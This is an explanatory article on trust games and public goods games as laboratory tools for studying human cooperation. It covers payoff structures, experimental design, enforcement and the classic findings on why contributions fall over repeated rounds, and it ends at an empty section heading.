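# Trust games and public goods games in the study of cooperation and its enforcement

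## What is a social dilemma, and how are the two games played?

The public goods game and the trust game are laboratory experiments in which people make choices about real money and each person's earnings depend partly on what others choose. Researchers in economics, psychology, anthropology and neuroscience use them to study when people cooperate even though acting selfishly would earn them more, and which penalties, rewards and rules keep cooperation going. In the public goods game, the members of a group decide how much of their own money to put into a shared fund. The experimenter enlarges the fund and splits it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. In the trust game, one person sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies the amount, and the recipient decides how much to send back.

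Both games are mixed-motive situations, in which the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. A bet between two people is a pure conflict, since one wins exactly what the other loses. Two drivers deciding which side of the road to use have no conflict. Most dealings between people fall between these extremes.

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive situation that meets two conditions set out by Dawes (1980) in *Social Dilemmas*. Each person earns more by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if nobody does. One of his examples comes from Eugene, Oregon, where the authorities asked residents to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. A single car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident is better off driving. But if they all drive, they are all worse off than if nobody had driven.

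The smallest social dilemma has two players. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, a district attorney separates two suspects and offers each a chance to confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves the maximum sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence, and if neither does, both serve a minimum one. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), a guide to such experiments, gives numerical payoffs with the same structure. If both players cooperate, each earns 5. If both defect (the usual word for not cooperating), each earns 3. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator earns 1.

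Defecting earns 7 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 3 instead of 1 against a defector. It is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. If both players defect, they earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each by cooperating. Neither can do better by switching alone, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium.

Some psychologists define social dilemmas more broadly. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, require only that not cooperating is sometimes tempting and that everyone is worse off if no one cooperates. Their definition includes the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each driver's best choice depends on whether the other will swerve. The public goods game meets the strict definition, while the trust game meets only the broader one.

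### The public goods game

A public good is something that people can use without using it up, and that nobody can stop them from using. Street lighting is an example because it benefits people whether or not they paid their taxes. A person who benefits without contributing is a free rider.

In the laboratory version each of *n* players receives an endowment of *y* tokens, which the experimenter later exchanges for cash. All players decide at the same moment how many tokens to contribute, and player *i*'s contribution is *gᵢ*. The earnings of player *i* are then

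πᵢ = *y* − *gᵢ* + *a*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *gₙ*)

or, in words, the endowment, minus the player's own contribution, plus a fixed fraction *a* of everything the group contributed. That fraction is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each member receives from one token in the fund.

The game is a dilemma only when the MPCR is between 1/*n* and 1, where private and common interests conflict. A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back *a*, so the player loses money whenever *a* is below 1. Every member receives *a*, so the group gets back *na* and makes money whenever *a* is above 1/*n*. With an MPCR above 1, even a selfish player would contribute everything, and with one below 1/*n*, contributions would lose money for the group as well.

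Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used groups of four, an endowment of 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4, which is within the four-player dilemma range of 0.25 to 1. If each player either contributes all 20 tokens or keeps them all, the earnings are as follows.

| Other players who contribute 20 | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from contributing 0 |
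|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

When all four players contribute, the fund holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. When nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, while the three contributors earn 24 each. The game meets both of Dawes's conditions because, in every row, a player earns 12 more tokens by free riding than by contributing, yet each player earns more when all contribute (32, bottom left) than when nobody does (20, top right).

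Thielmann and colleagues point out that the prisoner's dilemma is a public goods game with two players and an all-or-nothing choice. If each player starts with 6 tokens and the MPCR is two thirds, the four possible earnings are 10, 8, 6 and 4, which are the figures from the prisoner's dilemma above with 3 added to each.

Repeating the game a known number of times does not change the prediction for selfish players. Suppose a group plays ten rounds. In round ten, everyone free rides because there are no later rounds to influence. Everyone can foresee this in round nine, so they know that contributing then won't encourage others to contribute later, and they free ride again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Reasoning from the last decision back to the first is called backward induction.

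### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, introduced the standard version, which they called the investment game. Cox (2000), in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity*, sets out its rules. Two strangers in separate rooms each receive ten one-dollar bills. The second mover keeps that $10. The first mover may send the second mover any whole number of dollars from zero to ten, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The second mover then chooses how much of the tripled amount to return, and the game ends. If *s* is the amount sent and *r* the amount returned, the first mover ends with 10 − *s* + *r* and the second mover with 10 + 3*s* − *r*.

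Suppose the first mover sends $5. The second mover receives $15 and returns $7. The first mover finishes with $10 − $5 + $7 = $12 and the second mover with $10 + $15 − $7 = $18. Both have gained, and their combined total has risen from $20 to $30. The first mover would have broken even if the second mover had returned $5, one third of the $15 received.

The game has only two decisions, so backward induction starts with the second mover's choice. A selfish second mover returns nothing, because each dollar returned is a dollar lost and there is no later move that could repay it. A first mover who expects this also sends nothing, since sending *s* dollars would leave them with 10 − *s*. The pair finishes with a total of $20 instead of a possible $40. If the first mover had sent everything and the second mover had returned half of the money received, they would have finished with $15 and $25,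 respectively.

This prediction, like the one for the public goods game, assumes that players want only money for themselves and expect the same of others. Game theory does not require this assumption, because its payoffs stand for whatever a player prefers, and a player may prefer $12 and $18 to a more selfish division. Cox argues that researchers who treated generous behaviour as a refutation of game theory had evidence only against the assumption of selfishness. Economists use the term social preferences for preferences that give weight to other people's payoffs or intentions. A person whose social preferences are strong enough may feel no temptation to free ride, even with the payoffs in the table above. Participants do contribute and return substantial sums, and much of the research is about why.

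In a public goods game, all players move at the same time, with the same options and the same risk, so each must guess what the rest will do. In the trust game, only the first mover has to guess. The first mover can lose the entire $10, while the second mover sees how much has arrived before choosing and can never finish with less than $10. Cox includes this risk in his definition of trust, as an action that creates a gain to share and leaves the person who takes it open to loss if the other party keeps too much.

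Every token in the public fund increases the group's total earnings, whereas in the trust game only the first mover's decision does so, and the second mover just divides the result. The trust game falls outside Dawes's strict definition of a social dilemma because the first mover has no dominant strategy. Sending money is better if the second mover will return more than was sent, and worse otherwise.

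### How experimenters run the games

In a one-shot game the players have no future dealings with each other. Fehr and Gächter also count a series of rounds as one-shot if the chance of meeting the same people again is zero or negligible. They distinguish three ways of forming groups. Under partner matching, the same four people stay together for all ten rounds. Under stranger matching, the computer randomly divides the 24 people in the session into new groups of four before each round. Under perfect-stranger matching, no two people meet twice.

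Stranger matching approximates one-shot play. With 24 people in the room, a participant has a 1 in 1,771 chance of drawing the same three groupmates in the next round, but about a 36 per cent chance of meeting at least one of them again. Anonymity makes up for these repeat meetings, since participants cannot recognise a former groupmate.

Repeated play gives selfish people a reason to cooperate. If nobody knows which round will be the last, backward induction has no starting point, and cooperating now may benefit a player by keeping others cooperative later. This influence on others is strongest between two people. Dawes notes that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player knows exactly what the other did and can respond in the next round. In a larger group, a player who stops contributing to punish one free rider also hurts everyone else. Dawes therefore did not regard the repeated two-person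 game as representative of social dilemmas in general.

Experimenters can collect decisions in two ways. Under direct response, a second mover learns what the first mover sent before deciding how to react. Under the strategy method, the second mover states in advance how much to return from $3, from $6, and so on up to $30, and the experimenter carries out the instruction that applies. This yields ten answers per person instead of one and covers cases that rarely arise, though people's stated choices may not match what they would actually do. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods and reported that 16 found no difference. Punishment was an exception. According to a passage from their survey quoted in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I*, people punish significantly more often under direct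 response. Experiments that use the strategy method may therefore understate punishment.

Participants normally play for cash, so appearing generous costs them money, which it doesn't in a questionnaire. Experimental economics requires payment and bans deceiving participants, while experimental psychology has neither rule, according to Di Cagno, Güth and Sillari in *The better toolbox*. The instructions usually avoid loaded words. For example, Fehr and Gächter called the public good a "project" and described punishment as assigning "points".

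In a double-blind experiment, neither the other participants nor the experimenters can tell who made which choice, so participants have no reason to be generous just to look good. Cox achieved this by having each participant draw a sealed envelope containing a key marked with a letter. Participants later used their keys to collect their money from mailboxes marked with the same letters.

### What enforcement covers

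In this field, enforcement means any arrangement that raises the payoff from cooperation, or lowers the payoff from selfishness, compared with the bare game. It includes penalties and rewards, whether from an authority or from fellow players; reputation, which works when people can learn how someone behaved before and treat that person accordingly; and rules and contracts that bind people in advance. A sense of fairness or a bad conscience may have the same effect on behaviour, but these don't count as enforcement because they are motives that players bring with them. Berg and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude repeated dealings, binding commitments and threats of punishment, so that such motives would have to explain any money the second movers returned.

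Keeping enforcement out of a game can take some care. Fehr and Gächter prevented players from building individual reputations, even in fixed groups, by listing the other members' contributions in random order on the screen each round. Players could see that someone had free ridden, but not whether it was the same person as in the previous round.

With an MPCR of 0.4, a player gains 0.6 tokens for each token withheld, so a certain fine of more than 0.6 tokens per token withheld removes the dilemma by making full contribution the best choice even for a selfish player. But somebody has to watch the players and collect the fines, and Dawes stresses how expensive this can be. He describes a collective farm whose workers must support a policeman to stop them from selling produce privately, when the policeman could have been farming. In the four-player game, the group earns 128 tokens with full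 cooperation and 80 with none, so if enforcement uses up more than 48 tokens, the group would have been better off leaving the free riders alone. Researchers therefore judge an arrangement by the contributions it produces and by its efficiency, which is the group's earnings, after subtracting what punishment costs both those who punish and those they punish, compared with what full cooperation would yield.

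Paying for enforcement can also be a social dilemma. Everyone in the group benefits when a free rider starts to contribute, including members who paid nothing toward the punishment. Van Lange and colleagues call this a second-order dilemma, and a person who contributes to the fund but does not pay for enforcement is a second-order free rider.

A cheap and reliable contract would resolve the dilemma in the trust game, because the first mover could insist on a return of at least one third before sending anything. But in many real transactions, one side must deliver or pay first, and going to court may cost more than the sum at stake. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007) identifies these two features, non-simultaneous exchange and the lack of low-cost enforcement, as the reason so much of economic life depends on one party's trust and the other's trustworthiness.

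## Why did these games become standard tools, and what do the variants test?

Public goods experiments began as tests of a theory about groups. Many social scientists of the 1950s assumed that people with a common interest would act to further it, as workers who all want higher wages might join a union. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that they may not, even when every member is rational and would gain from joint action. In a large group, one member's effort hardly changes the outcome, and a member who does nothing still benefits from what the others achieve. Olson concluded that self-interested members of such a group will not act unless somebody coerces them or separately rewards those who help. He expected some voluntary effort in small groups, though usually too little. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that his argument soon became known as the "zero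 contribution thesis".

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, gave the best-known illustration of the same logic. A herdsman who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps all the proceeds from selling it, but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else who uses the pasture. Every herdsman reasons this way, and together they ruin the pasture. Pollution is the reverse case, in which people put waste into a commons instead of taking something out. Hardin thought that private property could protect a pasture but not the air, which nobody can fence, and he had little faith in appeals to conscience. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines.

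Olson and Hardin argued from theory and everyday examples. *Estimating the demand for public goods* (Bohm, 1972) reported one of the first experiments on the question. According to Ledyard's survey of the early experiments, *Public Goods* (1993), the Swedish broadcasting company paid a sample of Stockholm residents 50 kronor each to come to its premises in 1969. Bohm asked them for the most they would pay to watch a new half-hour comedy programme, and told them that the company would show it if the stated amounts added up to 500 kronor. Participants who would have to pay whatever they stated had a reason to understate their interest and let others cover the cost. They stated 7.61 kronor on average. Those who would pay a flat 5 kronor had a reason to exaggerate, but they stated only 7.73, and those who would pay nothing stated 8.78. Bohm concluded that economists may have overrated the risk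 of people misstating what a public good is worth to them.

Ledyard was not convinced, because Bohm had no way of knowing what the television programme was worth to anyone and so could not tell an honest answer from a careless one. Bohm's instructions also described an honest answer as something of a duty. Later experimenters avoided the measurement problem by replacing the programme with money, which let them set the value of every contribution.

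### The Marwell and Ames experiments

The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames developed such a design in the late 1970s. *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (Marwell and Ames 1981) reported twelve experiments. In the basic version, 32 high school students in Madison, Wisconsin, each had 225 tokens to divide between two investments. A token in the "individual exchange" earned its owner 1 cent. A token in the "group exchange" earned about 2.2 cents, split equally among the 80 members of the group. For each token contributed, a student therefore gave up 1 cent and got back less than 0.03 cents, an MPCR of 0.0275. The experimenters worked by telephone and post, so the students never met, and they went over the instructions with each student until they understood the payoffs.

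Marwell and Ames also asked prominent experts, nearly all of them economists, what theory predicted. Of the six who made predictions, four said the students would contribute nothing and another said less than 5 per cent. Some privately expected more, but their own forecasts averaged only about 20 per cent. The students contributed 42 per cent of their tokens, and most changes to the game made little difference.

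| Change from the basic game | Share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Unequal tokens, unequal returns from the fund, or both | 53% |
| Fund almost worthless below a threshold | 51% |
| Threshold and a group of four (members who could not profit from providing the good alone) | 60% |
| Experienced players, payoffs doubled | 47% |
| Payoffs multiplied by five | 28–35% |
| Second chance to contribute after news of the first | 46–50% |
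| Invented news that the group had contributed 7%, 48% or 88% | 43%, 50%, 44% |
| Fund reserved for a joint purchase, such as a party | 84% |
| Economics graduate students, payoffs doubled | 20% |

Even selfish students had some reason to contribute, because the fund paid out in steps of 2,000 tokens and each step was worth 55 cents to every member. Ledyard points out that a student who expected the total to fall just short of a step would profit from adding up to 54 tokens. But students in the first two experiments contributed 113 on average, about twice that number. Contributions seemed to fall in an experiment with higher stakes, although the size of the drop is uncertain because results varied with the interviewer. A student in that experiment could earn up to $33.25, and the average contributor still gave up more than $3.

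The economics students behaved much more as the experts had predicted. Doubled payoffs cannot explain the difference, since experienced high school students contributed 47 per cent at the same stakes. The high school students' age cannot explain it either, since undergraduates contributed about as much as they did. But Marwell and Ames tested only 32 economists, all in their first semester, and no graduate students from other fields. Economics might attract people who think this way or train them to, and the experiment cannot show which. The economists also differed in their views on fairness. More than three quarters of the other participants thought a fair person would contribute about half or more. Over a third of the economists refused to say what was fair or gave answers too complicated to classify, and the economists were about half as likely as the others to say that fairness had concerned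 them.

Experimental economists suspected that these studies were flawed and responded by repeating the game. Mark Isaac, Kenneth McCue and Charles Plott had groups, most with ten members, make the same decision over several rounds. Ledyard reports that groups earned 50 per cent of the possible gains in the first round, much as Marwell and Ames would have expected, but only 9 per cent by the fifth. The results supported what both the economists and the sociologists had expected, and the decline became a central puzzle of the field.

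### From the prisoner's dilemma to the investment game

Research on trust started in psychology. Morton Deutsch learned of the prisoner's dilemma from the mathematician Howard Raiffa, as he recalls in *A Personal Perspective on Social Psychology*, and believed he was probably the first psychologist to use it. Before publishing *Trust and suspicion* (1958), he checked the indexes of half a dozen leading social psychology textbooks and found the word "trust" in none of them. He described his research as the first attempt to study trust experimentally. He told some pairs to care about each other's winnings as well as their own, others to consider only their own, and others to try to beat their partner. Pairs with cooperative instructions mostly cooperated, while pairs with competitive instructions mostly defected.

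The prisoner's dilemma is a crude measure of trust. A player may defect because he fears that the other will, or because he expects cooperation and wants to exploit it, and the experimenter can't tell which from the choice alone. *Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals* (Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea, 1994) concluded that experimenters should study trust by looking at whether people are willing to play with a given partner, rather than whether they cooperate or defect. The usual version also forces players to cooperate fully or not at all, as Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues noted in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*. Deutsch came to regret how convenient the game was, writing that a torrent of studies followed his own, most of them without theoretical significance.

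Economists began studying trust through problems of exchange. Charness and Shmidov (2014), in *Trust and Reciprocity*, trace the idea to George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets in which sellers know more than buyers about the quality of the goods. In 1990 the economist David Kreps reduced the problem to a game with two moves. The first player decides whether to trust the second, who then decides whether to honour that trust. If the first player refuses, both get nothing. If the second player honours the trust, each gets $10, but if the second abuses it, the second gets $15 and the first loses $5. A selfish second player would take the $15, so the first should refuse, and both miss a gain of $10. The first player cannot exploit anyone, so a refusal cannot be motivated by greed. The second player's choice shows whether that person is trustworthy.

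Ernst Fehr, Georg Kirchsteiger and Arno Riedl applied the same order of moves to employment in 1993, in the gift-exchange game. Akerlof had suggested that employers may pay more than they need to as a kind of gift, which workers repay with effort. In the experiment, participants playing firms offered wages, and those playing workers accepted or waited for a better offer. A worker who accepted then chose an effort level between 0.1 and 1. More effort cost the worker money and earned the firm more, and the firm could not respond to low effort. Selfish workers would choose 0.1 at any wage. Workers also outnumbered firms, so competition for jobs should have pushed wages down to the minimum. But firms offered well above the minimum, and workers on average put in more effort when the wage was higher.

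In the gift-exchange game, a firm might offer a high wage because it trusts workers to repay it or because it wants to attract a worker. The investment game, which Berg and colleagues introduced in 1995, removed the market. It kept the two moves of Kreps's game but let both players choose amounts. Nearly all first movers sent something, although selfish players were predicted to send nothing.

### What the games offered researchers

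Much of the games' appeal comes from the prediction that selfish players will give nothing in either game, which makes departures from selfishness easy to see. Because players choose how much to give, researchers can also measure the size of those departures. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who would contribute 9 tokens out of 20 has to either cooperate or defect, so small effects of a new rule would go unnoticed. The trust game also yields two separate measures, the amount sent and the amount returned, from two people who face different temptations.

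The public goods game also works with groups of nearly any size, so researchers could use it to test Olson's claim that large groups do worse. Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas compared groups of four and ten in 1984. With an MPCR of 0.3, the groups of four contributed 19 per cent of their tokens and the groups of ten 33 per cent. With an MPCR of 0.75, the figures were 57 and 59 per cent. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the comparison to groups of up to 100 and again found no sign that size in itself reduces contributions.

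That does not quite refute Olson, because no experiment can change group size and hold everything else fixed. With an MPCR of 0.3, a contributed token is worth 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 tokens to a group of four but 10 × 0.3 = 3 tokens to a group of ten. To keep the group's return at 3 tokens, the experimenter would have to give the group of four an MPCR of 0.75, and each member would then lose less by contributing. Olson had in mind groups in which each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows, as it does in many real groups.

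Researchers can also add one rule at a time and measure its effect by comparing two groups with the same endowments and MPCR, one playing with the rule and one without. In *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, Chaudhuri (2010) surveys additions that include fines, expressions of disapproval and advice from earlier players. Thielmann and colleagues list versions tailored to vaccination, bribery and antibiotic prescribing.

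Ledyard also saw this flexibility as a danger. In a laboratory market, if one trader makes a mistake, another takes advantage of it, and the price barely moves. In a public goods game, a single member's odd choice affects everyone in the group, so small influences show up in the results, including those the experimenter never intended. He counted at least twelve decisions that go into even a simple public goods experiment, such as whether participants sit face to face and whether they learn the results. For each, at least one experiment had found an effect on contributions. Twelve yes-or-no decisions allow 4,096 designs, which helps explain why early results were so hard to compare.

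### Payment and deception

Economists and psychologists disagree about deception partly because some situations are hard to study without it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how people respond when most of their group has defected. In *Value Orientation and Conformity*, Liebrand, Wilke and colleagues told some players that the majority had defected and others that it had cooperated. Without deception, a researcher has to wait for such groups to arise, and those groups may differ from the rest in other ways. The strategy method avoids these problems without deceiving anyone.

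Saving money was another motive for deceiving participants. The 80-person groups of Marwell and Ames did not exist, and paying 80 real members would have cost far more. Economists also used deception. Bohm falsely told his participants that other groups were answering the same questions in other rooms. In a 1984 experiment intended to show that Marwell and Ames were wrong, Oliver Kim and Mark Walker tried to make five participants believe that they were among a hundred.

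Ledyard objects to deceiving participants because someone who suspects a trick may be playing a different game from the one in the instructions, and the researcher can't tell. He describes honesty as a public good among experimenters. A researcher who deceives participants gets data more easily but makes students suspicious of everyone who later recruits from the same pool. The argument is strongest for these games because so much in them depends on what participants believe about each other.

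Paying participants is difficult when a game can leave them with losses, because experimenters are reluctant to collect money from students. The psychologists Robyn Dawes, Jeanne McTavish and Harriet Shaklee faced this problem in a 1977 experiment with groups of eight, in which a cooperator among defectors could lose $8. They recruited students in sets of four friends, sent each friend to a different group, and had the four share their total winnings. Ledyard notes that adding $9.50 to every payoff would have been simpler. It would have removed the losses without changing the dilemma, because players would still have gained the same amount by defecting.

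### Changing what the fund does

In the standard game, every token contributed benefits the group. Many real projects, such as bridges, are worthless until they reach a certain size. Threshold games model such projects and test whether groups fail because members free ride or because they cannot coordinate. In Marwell and Ames's version, the fund paid almost nothing until the group had contributed 8,000 of its 18,000 tokens, when each member's return jumped from $0.68 to $4.00. If all 80 members contribute 100 tokens, they just reach the threshold, and a member who withdrew would save $1.00 but lose $3.32. Contributing is then the best choice even for a selfish person, provided that everyone else does so. But if nobody else contributes, one person's 225 tokens achieve nothing. The game therefore has one equilibrium in which the group reaches the threshold and another in which nobody contributes.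 Participants contributed 51 per cent of their tokens, almost exactly what they contributed without a threshold.

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues used a threshold to study how groups prevent a loss, with climate change in mind. In their collective-risk game, six players had €40 each and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group reached €120, the members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability known in advance. When that probability was 10 per cent, keeping everything was worth €36 on average, more than the €20 a player would have left after paying an equal share of the target, and none of the ten groups reached it. When the probability was 90 per cent, keeping everything was worth only €4, but still only five of ten groups coordinated well enough to reach the target.

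A common-pool resource is closer to Hardin's pasture, because what one person takes is no longer there for the others. In the version that Walker, Roy Gardner and Ostrom introduced in 1990, which Ledyard describes, a token that a player keeps earns 5, and a token invested in the resource earns 23 minus a quarter of the total number of tokens invested by all players. The group does best by investing 36 tokens in total, which earns 324 more than leaving the resource alone. But selfish players ignore the damage they do to each other's returns, and eight of them would invest 64 tokens in total and gain only 128. Participants with large endowments did even worse than this prediction. Contributors to a public fund tend to be more generous than theory predicts, but these results suggest that the same generosity may not protect a fishery or a pasture.

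The difference might lie in the payoffs or in how people think about taking. Framing experiments test the second possibility by keeping the payoffs the same and changing only the description. In a giving frame, players start with the tokens and may put them in the fund, while in a taking frame, the tokens start in the fund and players may withdraw them. In a closely related 1995 experiment, James Andreoni told some participants that investing in the fund would benefit the others and told the rest that investing privately would harm them. Those who heard about benefits contributed about twice as much, although the payoffs were identical.

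### Changing who contributes, when, and to which fund

Players in the standard game all start with the same endowment. In *Simultaneous and Sequential Provision under Endowment Heterogeneity*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) review experiments with unequal endowments and find that inequality tends to lower total contributions, though not in every experiment. Keser and colleagues found no significant change when endowments were mildly unequal and a decline when they were strongly unequal. In 1981, Marwell and Ames found no decline when some students had 165 tokens and others 405. Results are more consistent within groups, where rich players tend to contribute less than they would among equals and poor players often give up a larger share of what they have. In several experiments, rich and poor players contributed similar amounts, which suggests that many people think of a fair contribution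 as a sum rather than a percentage.

Fundraisers often announce a large first donation in the hope that others will follow. To test this, experimenters let one player, the leader, contribute before the rest. Hal Varian predicted in 1994 that this would not increase the total, because a selfish leader can contribute little and leave the followers to make up the difference. In two-person experiments by Gächter and colleagues, the total did not rise, but followers who saw a low contribution cut their own instead of making up the difference, so leaders gained little from moving first. Leadership helps more when the leader knows something that the others don't. Potters and colleagues told only the leader whether a contribution would return 0, 0.75 or 1.5 times its value, and contributions were significantly higher when the leader moved first than when both players moved at once. A contribution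 from such a leader is evidence that the fund is worth supporting. Zhao and colleagues combine leadership with inequality in a new three-player design, in which the richest player contributes first.

People also belong to several groups at once. A household may have to choose between flood defences for its own town and emissions cuts that would benefit everyone. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani, 2026) built this choice into an online threshold game with 171 groups of six. In each of 20 rounds, every player had one coin. If at least four of the six invested in the global fund, all six received 2 coins. In some groups, players could also invest locally, and if two members of a three-person subgroup did so, all three received 2 coins.

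The local option reduced global investment from 68.1 to 44.7 per cent of choices, and groups reached the global threshold in 43.2 per cent of rounds instead of 71.4. Players kept their coins about as often as before (28.4 per cent of the time, compared with 31.9), but they divided their contributions between two funds and often fell short in both. Average earnings fell slightly, from 34.6 coins to 32.4, even though the local fund gave players another way to earn. Raising the global reward from 2 to 2.5 coins brought global investment back up to 60.7 per cent, mostly at the expense of local investment. A group may therefore fail to provide a public good even when most of its members are willing to contribute.

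### Variants of the trust game

The binary trust game returns to Kreps's all-or-nothing choices. The first mover sends the whole endowment or keeps it, and the second mover returns either half of the multiplied amount or nothing. This loses the graded measures but lets researchers vary one payoff at a time and study what people consider before they trust someone. A careful first mover would look at what the second mover stands to gain by keeping the money, because a greater temptation makes betrayal more likely. In *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, Anthony Evans and Joachim Krueger report that first movers often decided without looking up those payoffs and concentrated on what they might win or lose. As a result, they trusted too often when the second mover was likely to betray them and too rarely when the second mover was likely to repay them.

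In a repeated trust game the same pair plays several rounds, so a second mover who keeps everything in one round may receive nothing in the next. This separates trustworthiness as a trait from returning money to encourage trust in later rounds. Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim compared games that always lasted five rounds with games in which each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, which also gives an average of five. Inexperienced players trusted about equally in both. With practice, first movers became less trusting in the fixed-length games, where they knew that the second mover would have no future rounds to protect in the last one.

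## Why do contributions start high and then fall?

In a repeated public goods game, players usually contribute about 40 to 60 per cent of their endowments in the first round and less in later rounds. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, put the usual starting point for small groups lower, at 30 to 50 per cent. In one of their treatments, groups of eight with an MPCR of 0.25 began at 41.8 per cent and ended at 12.6 per cent ten rounds later. Most players contribute nothing by the end of such games. Across 12 experiments with 1,042 participants, 73 per cent gave nothing in the last round, with a range from 54 to 89 per cent.

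The prediction for selfish players is therefore far off in round one but nearly right by round ten. Players may slowly learn that free riding pays. Selfish players may also contribute early on to keep others contributing, then stop when the end is near. Or many people may want to contribute only as long as others do, and become discouraged when others give less.

### What raises and lowers contributions

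People give more when a higher MPCR makes contributing cheaper. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, varied the MPCR and group size separately, using groups of four and ten. In the last round, 83 per cent of players gave nothing when the MPCR was 0.3, compared with 57 per cent when it was 0.75. Larger groups did worse only when the MPCR fell as the group grew, as it would if more users crowded the same facility.

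Critics objected that ten people are not a large group. Isaac and colleagues later tested groups of up to 100. They could not afford to pay everyone in cash, so they gave most students extra course credit, worth up to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Each round lasted several days, and anyone who missed one contributed nothing by default, which made free riding easier. Still, with an MPCR of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 cooperated more than groups of four and ten, according to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*. With an MPCR of 0.75, size made no significant difference. Very small groups may be an exception, since groups of two cooperated most in later experiments with a high MPCR.

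But Olson's claim was about large groups in which each member gets only a tiny share of the benefit. To test it, Weimann and colleagues connected laboratories at four German universities and formed groups of 60 and 100 people with MPCRs of 0.02 and 0.04. These groups contributed in much the same way as small groups with a far higher MPCR. But contributions were much lower with an MPCR of 0.02 than with 0.04, and groups of 100 contributed more than groups of 60 with the same MPCR.

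The cost of contributing cannot explain such a large difference, because a player loses 98 cents of each euro contributed when the MPCR is 0.02 and 96 cents when it is 0.04. The reward for cooperating together changes much more. In a group of 60, full cooperation turns each player's €1.20 into €1.44 at the lower MPCR and €2.88 at the higher one. In a group of 100, the figures are €2.40 and €4.80. Weimann and colleagues argue that people contribute more when the benefit of mutual cooperation is easy to see. They measure this by how far the MPCR exceeds 1/*n*, the point at which contributions start to benefit the group, and a second series of experiments supported the idea. Their argument concerns the level of contributions and does not explain why contributions fall.

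### Partners, strangers and a surprise restart

In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) designed an experiment to separate two explanations for the decline, learning and strategy. If learning causes it, players do not realise at first that free riding pays best, and contributions fall as more of them work it out. If strategy causes it, players know this from the start. A selfish player who believes that some groupmates may contribute if others do can still profit by contributing in the early rounds, to avoid discouraging them, and free riding towards the end.

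That strategy works only with people a player will meet again. Andreoni therefore compared 30 people under partner matching with 40 under stranger matching, all in groups of five for ten rounds. Each player had 50 tokens per round, and the MPCR was 0.5. If players were contributing strategically, partners should have given more than strangers at first, and the gap should have closed by round ten, when no rounds were left.

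Partners instead gave less than strangers in all ten rounds. Partners' contributions fell from 24.1 tokens to 5.8, while strangers' fell from 25.4 to 12.2. In the last round, 70 per cent of partners gave nothing, compared with 42.5 per cent of strangers. Learning does not easily explain this gap either, because both groups had played the same game the same number of times.

Andreoni ran the experiment twice. After round ten of the second run, he unexpectedly told the players that they would play another ten rounds, although his budget allowed only three. In the first round after the restart, the 15 partners contributed on average only 0.2 tokens less than they had in round one. Six gave the same amount as in round one, five gave more and four gave less. Their contributions in the next two rounds were also close to those of rounds two and three. Strangers' contributions rose from 9.9 tokens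 to 14.5 but fell to 5.3 by the third round after the restart.

Learning alone does not easily explain this rebound. If it were the only cause of the decline, contributions should have stayed low. Players who have worked out that they get back only half a token for each one they put in the fund will not forget it when the experimenter announces more rounds.

Only three groups of partners took part in the restart, so the result needed replication. Croson (1996), in *Partners and strangers revisited*, repeated the experiment with groups of four and also found a larger rebound among partners. But her partners contributed more than her strangers in the first ten rounds, the reverse of Andreoni's result. Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, collected 13 comparisons, including their own. Strangers gave more in four, partners gave more in five, and four showed no difference.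 The restart effect is therefore better supported than Andreoni's finding that strangers contribute more. Strangers also behave less predictably, which may be why the results vary so much.

Croson concluded that her results could fit strategic play but not simple learning. Andreoni had already recognized how selfish players might produce a rebound. A player may understand that free riding pays in a single round without reasoning backwards from the last round to the first. Such a player would free ride in round ten, when there was nothing left to gain from cooperating, but might contribute again in round eleven.

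With enough practice, players of this kind should learn to defect from the start. In an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker, participants played 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, and cooperation still recovered at the start of each one. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a longer test, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. For several days, players defected earlier and earlier in each game, as if they were learning backward induction. This stopped after about a week, well short of everyone defecting. About 40 per cent of players did not shift towards early defection, even when this cost them a significant amount.

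### Measuring conditional cooperation

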